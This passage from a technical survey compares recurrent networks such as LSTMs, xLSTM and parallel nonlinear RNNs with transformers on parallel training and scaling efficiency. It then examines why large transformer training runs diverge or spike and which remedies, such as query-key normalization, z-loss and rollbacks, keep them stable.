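2. For every step in parallel, compute the error r_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t) − h_t and the derivative J_t of F with respect to the previous state.
3. Use a scan to find corrections δ_t that satisfy the linear recurrence δ_t = J_t × δ_(t−1) + r_t.
4. Add the corrections to the states, and repeat until the errors are negligible.

Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing it with a linear approximation, can correct guesses for all the states of a recurrence at once. For the recurrence h_t = (h_(t−1)² + 1)/2, starting from 0, the first three states are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.6953. If the initial guess is 0.5 for all of them, the first round of corrections gives 0.5, 0.625 and 0.6875, and the second gives the exact values. The method computes the same function as the ordinary recurrence, so it doesn't shorten the path the gradient has to travel.

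Each round makes at least one more state exact, so a sequence of T tokens never needs more than T rounds. Running all T rounds, however, would be slower than the ordinary calculation. Gonzalez shows that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T when the recurrence is stable, meaning that small disturbances to the state die out. In a chaotic recurrence, where small disturbances grow, the method converges too slowly to be worthwhile. Stability has a drawback for a language model, because the influence of early tokens also dies out.

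Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) applied the method to large language models in *ParaRNN*. They changed the LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU, so that the matrices acting on the state were diagonal. Three rounds were enough in every case they tested. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan. Their programs ran up to 665 times as fast as a plain step-by-step implementation, though a well-optimised sequential program would have been a harder test.

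Mishra and colleagues doubt that this approach is the best one. Full matrices make it too computationally demanding, while diagonal ones stop the numbers in the state from influencing each other within the recurrence. The number of rounds a new design needs is also unknown in advance. They therefore ran their own nonlinear recurrence one step at a time. Its state is a matrix instead of a list, which gives the GPU enough arithmetic at each step to use its matrix hardware without needing a large batch.

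### Recurrent and hybrid models in 2026

Both approaches have produced language models with about 7 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues' models are mixtures of experts with 1.1 billion active parameters. The table compares each study's models with transformers from the same study. The two studies used different test texts, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Model | Computation of the recurrence in training | Perplexity | Transformer's perplexity |
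|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danieli and colleagues | Mamba-2 | Parallel, linear | 8.62 | 9.55 |
| Danieli and colleagues | Adapted LSTM | Newton's method with scans | 9.16 | 9.55 |
| Danieli and colleagues | Adapted GRU | Newton's method with scans | 9.19 | 9.55 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Mamba-2 | Parallel, linear | 13.73 | 14.94 |
| Mishra and colleagues | M²RNN | One step at a time | 13.80 | 14.94 |
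| Mishra and colleagues | GRU | One step at a time | 14.80 | 14.94 |

Mishra and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, using 64 GPUs. Each run took 14 to 20 hours for about 24,000 updates, or two to three seconds per update. Modern GPUs and better programs have made even step-by-step training practical at about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. Danieli and colleagues trained their adapted LSTM with roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter under Chinchilla's rule. Today's largest runs use well over 10,000 times as much, so these results don't show that nonlinear recurrence would be practical or competitive at that scale.

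Recurrent networks are also worse than transformers at recalling details, which the perplexities don't show. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, while a recurrent network has to fit the whole text into a state of fixed size. On tasks that require finding facts in a text, Mishra and colleagues found that recurrent networks with a list as their state scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and another linear design, Gated DeltaNet. Those two did worse than transformers.

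Developers of commercial models, including IBM, therefore combine recurrent layers with attention, commonly using one attention layer in every eight. Mishra and colleagues' hybrid of this kind reached a perplexity of 13.00, better than any purely recurrent model in their comparison. Replacing one layer of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with their nonlinear layer lowered its perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by at most 6%. A hybrid can thus include some sequential computation and keep most of the benefit of parallel training.

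Nonlinear recurrence can be worthwhile despite this drawback because some tasks are sequential by nature. One is parity, which means tracking whether the number of ones so far in a text is odd or even. In single-layer tests, Danieli and colleagues' adapted LSTM and GRU got every answer right, while Mamba-2 and a transformer did little better than guessing. But a linear recurrence can track parity if it can multiply its state by −1 each time it reads a one, and researchers have made this possible in newer versions of Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 therefore fails because of its particular restrictions, not because it is linear.

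For harder tasks, such as following a long series of rearrangements of five objects, theory favours nonlinear recurrence over transformers of fixed depth and diagonal linear networks. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between parallelism and expressive power. General nonlinear recurrent networks still usually have to process text one token at a time in training, so the paper proposes making each step shorter. In a puzzle game and in language models trained on about a billion tokens, recurrent networks did best with two to four layers. Fewer layers could make each step faster, but the study doesn't demonstrate faster training on long texts.

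The sequential obstacle therefore came from nonlinear recurrences like the LSTM's and the methods developers used to compute them, not from recurrent networks in general. Removing it did not require recent mathematics. Gonzalez traces the parallel scan to 1973, when Harold Stone developed it for an early parallel computer, and finds that all the ingredients of the Newton approach had existed for at least thirty years before researchers combined them in 2023. But in 2017, developers who wanted to train on long texts with many chips had no proven recurrent network that could do it, and the transformer was ready to use.

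## Was the transformer an enabling contribution, an efficiency gain, or both?

Researchers usually compare transformers with LSTMs by how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, which leaves out speed. In the earlier example with 500 chips, an update took the recurrent network 0.1 seconds and the transformer 0.002 seconds, although both did the same arithmetic. The two networks would be equal in a comparison per FLOP, but the transformer would train 50 times faster. If it also needed only a tenth of the FLOP to reach a given loss, it would get there 500 times sooner, because any gain per FLOP multiplies the gain from parallel training.

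### Three families of small language models

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison for language. They trained three families of models on web text:

- A modern transformer has pre-norm RMSNorm, rotary embeddings and SwiGLU, a gated activation function in the feed-forward layers.
- An early transformer goes back to post-norm layer normalization and to older choices of position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule.
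- A one-layer LSTM follows a 2017 recipe by Melis and colleagues, which represents strong practice from before the transformer.

The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens. For each family, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, then fitted a curve that gives the best rate for any size. They also removed dropout, the random switching-off of units, from the LSTM recipe because a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it.

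They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the irreducible loss, and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

| Model | Scaling exponent | Increase in compute that halves the loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the irreducible loss), and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 (2.5 above it). Extrapolating the fitted curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a gain of about 77 times. Forethought quotes 91, a figure from the first version of the study. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times at about 10^19 FLOP, where the fitted curves give roughly 50. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, from a statistical analysis of published models, was only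 7.2.

The transformer close to the 2017 design and the one with four later changes scale almost identically. The earlier design already had most of the transformer's advantage in exponent over the LSTM, 0.022 out of 0.026. Together, the four changes give a gain of only 1.33, compared with 3.55 when their individually measured gains are multiplied.

### Was the LSTM a fair baseline?

These gains come from fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues used the individual training curves instead, the gain at a loss of 5.3 was 5.9-fold rather than 7.9-fold. The larger gains also rely on extrapolation. By the usual formula, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, but the LSTM's fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10^17, so the 29-fold gain seems to lie somewhat beyond the LSTM data. The 77-fold gain is at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 500 times the compute of the largest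 LSTM run.

Small errors in the exponents matter over such distances. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues make the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the losses at 10^16 FLOP stay the same, the 2017 gain becomes about 40 with the smaller difference and 140 with the larger one.

Tuning may be a bigger source of error. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that a thorough search for good settings at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent.

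The transformers also became deeper as they grew, from 2 layers to 16, while the LSTM always had one. Some evidence suggests that this did not put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), going from two to four layers made LSTM language models about 1.5% less accurate. Anokhin and colleagues compared recurrent and non-recurrent networks built from transformer blocks, with about the same compute per token. A recurrent network with 2 layers reached a loss of about 3.51, roughly the same as the best non-recurrent one, which had 16. Across their tests, non-recurrent networks kept improving up to 16 or 32 layers, while recurrent ones did best with a few. Recurrent networks may need fewer layers because they apply them again at every token.

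The models also differed, less obviously, in where their parameters were. With a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the token embedding table took up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters were in the layers. As the LSTM grew, nearly all its extra compute went into scoring every possible next token rather than processing the text so far. An LSTM that divided its compute differently might have scaled better, but the failure of the second layer suggests that adding more recurrence would not have been enough, at least without residual connections and normalization.

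The short sequences could bias the result in either direction. The transformer could not benefit from long documents because each sequence had only 128 tokens, so its measured advantage may be too small. But Gundlach and colleagues also cut off the LSTM's gradient after 32 tokens, as the 2017 recipe recommends. This may have made the transformer's advantage too large, because the LSTM had no direct training signal for links between more distant words, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens.

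### Tokens late in the text

LSTMs fall behind transformers more clearly on longer sequences. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both on the same text in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a sequence as well as the transformers did, but could not match them on later tokens. The study compared models with equal numbers of parameters, excluding the vocabulary table, rather than equal compute. At this length, attention adds few operations unless the model is very narrow, so models with equal parameters use roughly equal compute.

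*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that a standard LSTM made effective use of about 200 tokens of context on two datasets, and that changing its settings, including its size, did not raise this limit. The model was sensitive to the order of nearby words but much less sensitive to the order of distant ones.

If this limit holds at every scale, the LSTM's loss has a floor that more compute cannot lower, because no network can predict the next token better than the text it uses allows. Suppose the best possible loss is 2.0 with 200 tokens of context and 1.9 with 1,000. An LSTM that never uses more than 200 tokens would then level off at 2.0, and the transformer's gain at any lower loss would be undefined. The LSTM's curve would look like an ordinary power law until it came close to 2.0. Gundlach and colleagues' models stopped at losses more than twice that high, so their experiments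 could not have detected such a floor.

Limited use of context could also explain a lower exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more training data, using two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched results for transformers trained on two datasets. If models improve with more data partly by learning to use more distant words, a network that cannot use those words should improve more slowly.

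This is only an inference, because the theory concerns runs limited by data rather than compute, and the tests did not include LSTMs. It also can't fully explain the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found, since their sequences were shorter than the 200 tokens an LSTM can use.

### Deeper LSTMs on speech

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, gave the LSTM several of the features it lacked in the language experiments. Their LSTMs had multiple layers, with layer normalization in each and residual connections around all but the first. At Amazon, they trained these LSTMs and transformers to predict the next stretch of sound, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands.

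The transformers still scaled better, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for the LSTMs. Halving the part of the loss above the irreducible level took 34 times the compute with a transformer and 64 times with an LSTM. By the earlier formula, the transformer's gain grows as C^0.15, or about 1.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.9-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' results. Residual connections and normalization may have narrowed the difference, but the change from text to speech may have too, and these two studies are not enough to separate the causes.

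The LSTM was the better model at small sizes, so the transformer's overall advantage in speech came entirely from scaling. Droppo and Elibol also found that a single irreducible loss, 0.306, fitted both kinds of network, so they saw no sign that the LSTM's loss would level off at a higher value than the transformer's.

### Recurrent networks with a transformer's other parts

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, reached a lower loss than a transformer modelled on Llama 2 at every level of compute they tested, the reverse of the usual result. Their version of xLSTM stores its state as a matrix, trains in parallel, and alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does with attention layers. Their 672 training runs used models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and between 2.8 × 10^18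 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The length of the text is part of the reason. Most of the runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, at which attention takes a substantial share of a transformer's compute, and Beck and colleagues counted these operations in full. Recurrence takes less compute, so a developer can train a larger xLSTM than transformer on the same compute budget. Beck and colleagues found that, among the models that were best for their compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size had about the same loss. With longer sequences, the best size for a given budget fell markedly for transformers but only slightly for xLSTM.

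Beck and colleagues helped develop xLSTM, and they trained both kinds of model with a recipe derived from one for xLSTM, which may have favoured xLSTM. They compared only loss, not performance on tasks such as finding facts in a long text. Still, the study covers far larger models than any of the LSTM comparisons, and it is strong evidence that a network can match a transformer's loss per FLOP without attention.

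Danieli and colleagues started from a standard transformer, replaced attention with an adapted LSTM cell, and added two components from Mamba. At 7 billion parameters, this network had a lower perplexity than their transformer, and a single-layer version solved a simple recall task perfectly. These results also suggest that the old LSTM cell was less of a problem than the network around it.

Mishra and colleagues attribute the LSTM's weakness mainly to the size of its state. An ordinary LSTM stores its state as a list of numbers, and the matrices that update the list grow with the square of its length, so a list 10 times as long needs 100 times as many weights. Storing the state as a matrix avoids most of this growth. In their tests, networks with larger states had lower perplexity and better recall. But the networks of Danieli and colleagues, whose adapted cells also store only lists, still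 outperformed a transformer on perplexity. The size of the state seems to matter more for recalling details than for matching the transformer's perplexity.

These designs are evidence about which parts of the transformer were essential. But none of them existed in 2017 and all of them borrow from the transformer, so they are only weak evidence of what developers could have built without it.

### Four effects of the transformer

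The transformer had several effects, and they do not all belong in the same category. The table classifies each one relative to the LSTMs of 2017.

| Effect | Kind of contribution | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel training | Enabling, for long texts on many chips | Strong |
| Use of long context | Probably enabling | Moderate |
| Depth through residual connections | Mostly an efficiency gain in language models | Moderate |
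| Lower loss per FLOP at small scale | Efficiency gain that grows with compute | Strong for small text models, weak far beyond them |

An LSTM computes each hidden state from the previous one, so no tuning could have let it process all positions in a sequence in parallel during training. However, ByteNet and ConvS2S had already removed this limit by using convolutional layers. For parallel training, the transformer was therefore an enabling contribution relative to the LSTM, but not relative to these convolutional networks.

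Two studies found that LSTMs make poor use of distant words, and one found that larger LSTMs did no better. The missing experiment would train an LSTM on long documents with more and more compute until its loss levels off. Without it, we can't tell whether this weakness puts a ceiling on LSTM performance or only slows improvement.

Google's LSTM translation system already had residual connections before the transformer appeared in 2017. With the transformer, language models kept benefiting from more layers, but the benefit was modest. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By their scaling law, making up a 3% difference takes about one and a half times as many parameters. Developers without very deep networks could therefore have used wider layers instead, with a moderate loss of efficiency, provided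 they could train at least a few layers.

At around 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's gain per FLOP is a factor of 6 to 8. The LSTM was still improving steadily at that scale, so a compute ceiling cannot explain the gain. It is an ordinary efficiency gain, though a large one. How it continues to grow with scale is much less certain, and the speech results show that the transformer does not start with an advantage in every field.

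### The case for each answer

One argument for calling the transformer an efficiency gain is that no LSTM in these experiments stopped improving. The LSTM's scaling curve is less steep than the transformer's, but it falls towards the same irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply that an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a modern transformer trained with 10^22. That is an enormous amount of compute, but the largest training runs today use more. On this view, parallel training only shortens training time, and the transformer's contribution is a compute saving that grows with scale.

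This argument depends on the LSTM's curve continuing unchanged for more than eight orders of magnitude past the largest run. The 200-token limit is a reason to doubt this. Also, if an LSTM run would take decades, its developer cannot use that much compute in practice, which is one way a method can reach its ceiling.

One argument for calling the transformer an enabling contribution is that developers in 2017 could not have trained an LSTM on long documents with thousands of chips, whatever its loss per FLOP. A laboratory that had kept the LSTM and been given 77 times as much compute would have had trouble using it. The transformer's advantage per FLOP, by contrast, did not depend on anything unique to attention, since recurrent networks now match or beat transformers on average loss. But this argument does not account for the gain in small runs, where neither the number of chips nor the length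 of the text limited the LSTM.

The transformer was both an enabling contribution and an efficiency gain, and either could have existed without the other. A transformer that had to process its training text one token at a time would reach the same loss with the same number of operations, so it would keep its whole advantage per FLOP, but it could not make good use of a large cluster. If developers in 2017 had known how to train an LSTM in parallel, they could have used many more chips, but each FLOP would still have lowered the loss by less than in a transformer. A single compute-equivalent gain therefore measures only one of the two contributions, the advantage per FLOP.

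The answer also depends on which architecture the transformer is compared with. The transformer both saved compute relative to the LSTMs of 2017 and made it possible to use more compute in training. It has not been shown to have either advantage over xLSTM, which also trains in parallel, when the two are compared on average loss. Its clearest remaining advantage over recurrent networks is in recalling details from earlier in a text.

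## Why do large transformer training runs diverge, and what keeps them stable?

Transformers can use thousands of chips at once, but a large training run also has to keep working for weeks or months. A run can diverge or have loss spikes, in which the loss jumps within a few steps and usually comes back down. Developers prepare for both by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model they can restart from.

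### Two troubled runs from 2022

The loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that PaLM's developers returned each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it, so they redid at least 2,000 steps in total.

The spikes did not recur when the developers trained on the same batches from other checkpoints, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026). A spike evidently depends on the state of the model as well as on the data, so bad text alone would not explain it. In Chen and colleagues' own small models, skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next spike by a few steps.

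Meta's OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters, also diverged. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 992 GPUs for about two months. Whenever the loss diverged, they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimizer partway through, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Each discarded day of training wasted about 24,000 GPU-hours, in addition to the time lost to hardware failures.

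### Attention that saturates

To set how much one position draws on another, attention takes the dot product of a query and a key and divides it by the square root of their dimension, d. Softmax then turns these scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

If every number in the queries and keys triples, the scores grow ninefold, to 18, 9 and 0. The weights become 0.9999, 0.0001 and practically zero. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), so for the largest weight it falls from 0.22 to 0.0001. Almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys through the softmax, so the model can hardly learn to attend to anything else.

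In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues saw attention scores grow while training a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. They addressed this with query-key normalization, which normalizes each query and key before multiplying them. If each normalized vector has d entries and a root mean square of 1, no score can exceed d/√d, or √d. With d = 128, the limit is 11.3, although learned scale factors can raise it.

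Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that attention scores grow because the queries and keys get larger, not because they line up better. When they forced the largest score in a 10-million-parameter model to various values, the loss began to rise at around 1,000. By 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

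Another remedy shrinks the weights when necessary and leaves the attention calculation unchanged. Many recent models use the optimizer Muon, which adjusts each matrix of weights by about the same amount in every direction. Attention scores can grow quickly under Muon, so in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI combined it with a rescaling step called QK-Clip to make MuonClip. QK-Clip rescales the query and key weights only when the largest attention score exceeds a limit. If the limit is 100 and the score reaches 400, for example, QK-Clip can multiply both sets of weights by √(100/400), or 0.5, which brings the score back to 100.

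*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes using QK-Clip for the same purpose. QK-Clip may not be enough at high learning rates. In a test on small transformers, *Musec* (2026) found that MuonClip did better than plain Muon, but that the loss still oscillated throughout training.

### Output scores that drift, and numbers that computers cannot store

A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called an output logit, and another softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not keep the logits near zero.

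The logits drift because of how the optimizer works. The gradients on the different tokens' logits always add up to zero, so steps proportional to the gradient would leave the average logit unchanged. AdamW, the standard optimizer, instead divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size, which is smaller for rare tokens than for common ones. The steps then no longer cancel, and the average can move a little in the same direction thousands of times.

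This drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic. But developers usually train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is fast but imprecise. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Suppose three logits drift from 2, 1 and 0 to −298, −299 and −300. BF16 rounds −299 to −300, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on models with 28 million parameters, using a very high learning rate and 28 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. Models that stored and computed the last layer entirely in BF16 failed first, followed by those that computed it in BF16 but stored its weights more precisely. Models that used 32-bit numbers throughout the last layer stayed stable in all five runs, even though their logits still grew. This is good evidence that rounding turns drift into divergence, at least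 at such learning rates, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may not fully carry over to larger models trained at normal rates.

The PaLM team introduced the usual remedy, z-loss, which adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum that the softmax divides by. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, log Z is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.0006. After the drift in the example, log Z is −298 and the penalty is 8.9, more than most language models' entire loss, so training pulls the logits back long before that point. In Chen and colleagues' tests, z-loss prevented the failures. Subtracting the average from the last layer's weights after each step also prevented them, as did using a simpler optimizer for that layer.

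OPT-175B had a different problem with number formats because its weights were in FP16, which cannot store numbers above 65,504 and turns a gradient as small as 10^−8 into zero. To keep small gradients from becoming zero, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss by a scaling factor, which enlarged every gradient, then divided the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. If a gradient overflowed, the software skipped that update and lowered the factor.

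When runs diverged, the scaling factor fell towards zero while the activations in the last layer grew sharply. The team therefore looked for checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations would shrink afterwards. Resetting the factor rescued only some runs, so overflow was probably often a symptom of growing activations rather than the original cause. BF16 has almost the same range as a 32-bit format, which makes overflow rare, but its coarser rounding makes drifting logits more dangerous.

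### Steps that are too large

AdamW changes each parameter by approximately

η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, m and √v are equal and the step is about η.

A sudden change in the gradient upsets this balance when v changes more slowly than m. Suppose a gradient has been near zero, then jumps to 0.1 and stays there. With a common setting, m moves 10% of the way to its new value at each step and v moves 0.1%. After 12 steps, m has reached 72% of its new value but √v only 11%, so the step is more than six times η. If v instead moves 5% of the way at each step, the largest step is about 1.1η. Wortsman and colleagues cite several studies in which making v adapt faster removed loss spikes. But OPT-175B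 already used the 5% setting, so a slow v cannot explain all of its instability.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusual batch. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, clipping shrinks the gradient until its length equals the threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, clipping divides every number in a gradient of length 5 by 5, which preserves its direction. Zhang and colleagues lowered their threshold from 1 to 0.3 early in training and found this helped. A stronger measure is to skip the update. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on Ant Group's Ling models, describes doing this when the loss spikes and mixing the skipped data into later batches.

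Even a normal step can be too large if the loss curves sharply. Take a single parameter x with the loss ½λx², where λ measures the curvature. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves x at every step, while 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so x alternates in sign and grows. Training tends to increase the curvature until it reaches the stability limit, which is 2/η in this example. The loss may then spike and move the parameters to a flatter region where training is stable again, which would explain why many spikes disappear on their own.

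Learning-rate warmup lets a model reach a flatter region of the loss landscape before the learning rate is high. Post-norm transformers needed it, and it also helps pre-norm transformers. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, the larger models were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 unless the warmup was long.

### Learning rates for wider networks

A learning rate that suits a small model can make a large one diverge. AdamW changes each of a unit's weights by about the learning rate, η, regardless of how many weights the unit has. If all these changes push the unit's output in the same direction, doubling the width doubles the effect of a step on that output.

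The maximal update parametrization, or μP, compensates for this by scaling the learning rate of most layers in inverse proportion to the width and adjusting the starting weights. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, for example, the μP learning rate for those layers is 0.000625 at a width of 4,096. Developers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one, where repeating the search would be expensive.

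*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar rule. In small experiments, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so this rule also divides the learning rate by the width. The rates ranged from 0.0008 for the smallest model to 0.00014 for the largest.

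Wortsman and colleagues confirmed that μP keeps the best learning rate roughly constant as models grow, which reduces the tuning needed to find a good rate. But in their tests, μP did not lower the loss or widen the range of usable rates, and high rates still required query-key normalization to prevent saturated attention.

### Large-model failures in small models

Few researchers can afford to study training failures in models the size of PaLM, so Wortsman and colleagues looked for the same failures in much smaller ones. They trained transformers with up to 4.8 billion parameters, usually for 100,000 steps, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. A full run with 1.2 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the compute used to train OPT-175B.

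At high learning rates, small models failed in the same ways as large ones, and the same remedies worked:

- Without query-key normalization, attention scores grew until training diverged, and larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, even the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at 0.3.
- Output logits drifted in models of every size when the researchers used neither z-loss nor weight decay. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, they became very negative towards the end of training. Adding z-loss solved the problem.

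Wortsman and colleagues also used the small models to predict instability in a larger one. Every run in which an attention score had exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest scores at each model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it without query-key normalization, and it diverged. Its largest attention score was also close to the value predicted from the curve.

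They also found a less visible failure. As models grew, their gradients shrank, and at 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3 they were about as small as AdamW's default ε of 10^−8. AdamW divides each update by √v + ε, where √v is a running estimate of gradient size, so when √v equals ε the step is half as large as it should be. The model then gradually stops learning, without a loss spike. Lowering ε to 10^−15 improved the loss.

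High learning rates are an imperfect substitute for size. The 4.8-billion-parameter model diverged at a learning rate of 0.01, which is 25 to 33 times the rates that the K2-Horizon team used for models of 3.7 and 7 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues also focused mainly on slow divergence rather than the short spikes that occurred during PaLM's training.

### How recent runs have fared

Several developers have since trained very large models with little trouble. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train in 2024, and DeepSeek reported no rollbacks. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) calls the process "remarkably stable". The Allen Institute for AI used query-key normalization and z-loss in OLMo 2 after its earlier models had loss spikes. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with MuonClip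 and no loss spikes.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) records only one loss spike while training a mixture of experts with 11 billion active parameters. But this took constant monitoring for other problems: Muon's calculations sometimes became numerically unstable in low precision, some experts stopped contributing even though the router still sent them tokens, and activations exploded in a few experts.

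DeepSeek had more difficulty with its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. The developers traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They limited the values inside the experts to a fixed range. They also had the router choose experts using parameters from several steps earlier, so that a sudden change in the network could not immediately change the routing. This second technique slowed training by about 20% while active, but the software switched it on only after a spike. The developers do not fully understand why either technique works.

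*K2-Horizon* gives the most detailed account. It counts a spike whenever the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In the table, a rollback means going back more than 250 steps.

| Model's total parameters | Steps | Spikes, including discarded work | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 1 | 453 |
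| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 33 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 450,000 | 376 | 40 | 4,217 |

The largest model needed the most rollbacks per step, but the 7-billion-parameter model was less stable than two larger ones. Data alone cannot explain this difference, because the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order. The 7-billion-parameter model had twice the learning rate of the 32-billion-parameter model, which may have contributed.

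Clipping was not enough to keep the 375-billion-parameter model stable. It took effect on 1.5% of steps in the first part of training and 0.5% in the second. The size of the gradient clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it.

An unstable state can persist through repeated restarts. In one stretch of the run, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Training resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point. It failed again a thousand steps later and resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 worked.

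Many spikes do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on continued training with biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found almost the same loss on held-out data. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have little effect, from wide ones, which can push a model's test results close to random guessing. During the training of K2-Horizon's predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025), developers rolled back only after wide spikes.

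### A ceiling or a cost?

If developers can always restart a run, instability only wastes compute. The K2-Horizon figures allow a rough estimate of how much was wasted in training the 375-billion-parameter model. The first part of training had 29 rollbacks, the deepest of 4,217 steps, and the second part had 11, the deepest of 3,761. If all the others were barely over 250 steps, the run discarded about 17,000 steps, or 4% of its final length. If every rollback was as deep as the deepest in its part, the run discarded 164,000 steps, or 36%. A technique that prevented all of them would therefore have been worth a compute multiplier between 1.04 and 1.36, which is in the range of ordinary efficiency gains. The absolute amounts are still large, since the deepest rollback alone discarded about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, some 6,000 times the compute used to train the smaller transformer of 2017.

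It is harder to estimate how much lowering the learning rate worsens the final model. Nobody knows how good OPT-175B would have been at its original rate, because it could not finish training at that rate. The effect also depends on scale. Without query-key normalization, both the highest stable learning rate and the best learning rate fall as models grow. Developers eventually have to train below the best rate only if the stable limit falls faster, in which case the harm grows with model size. Wortsman and colleagues' 4.8-billion-parameter model diverged at learning rates far above normal, so the limit would probably not have mattered much for a model of that size. Dehghani and colleagues' larger vision model shows that the limit can matter in practice.

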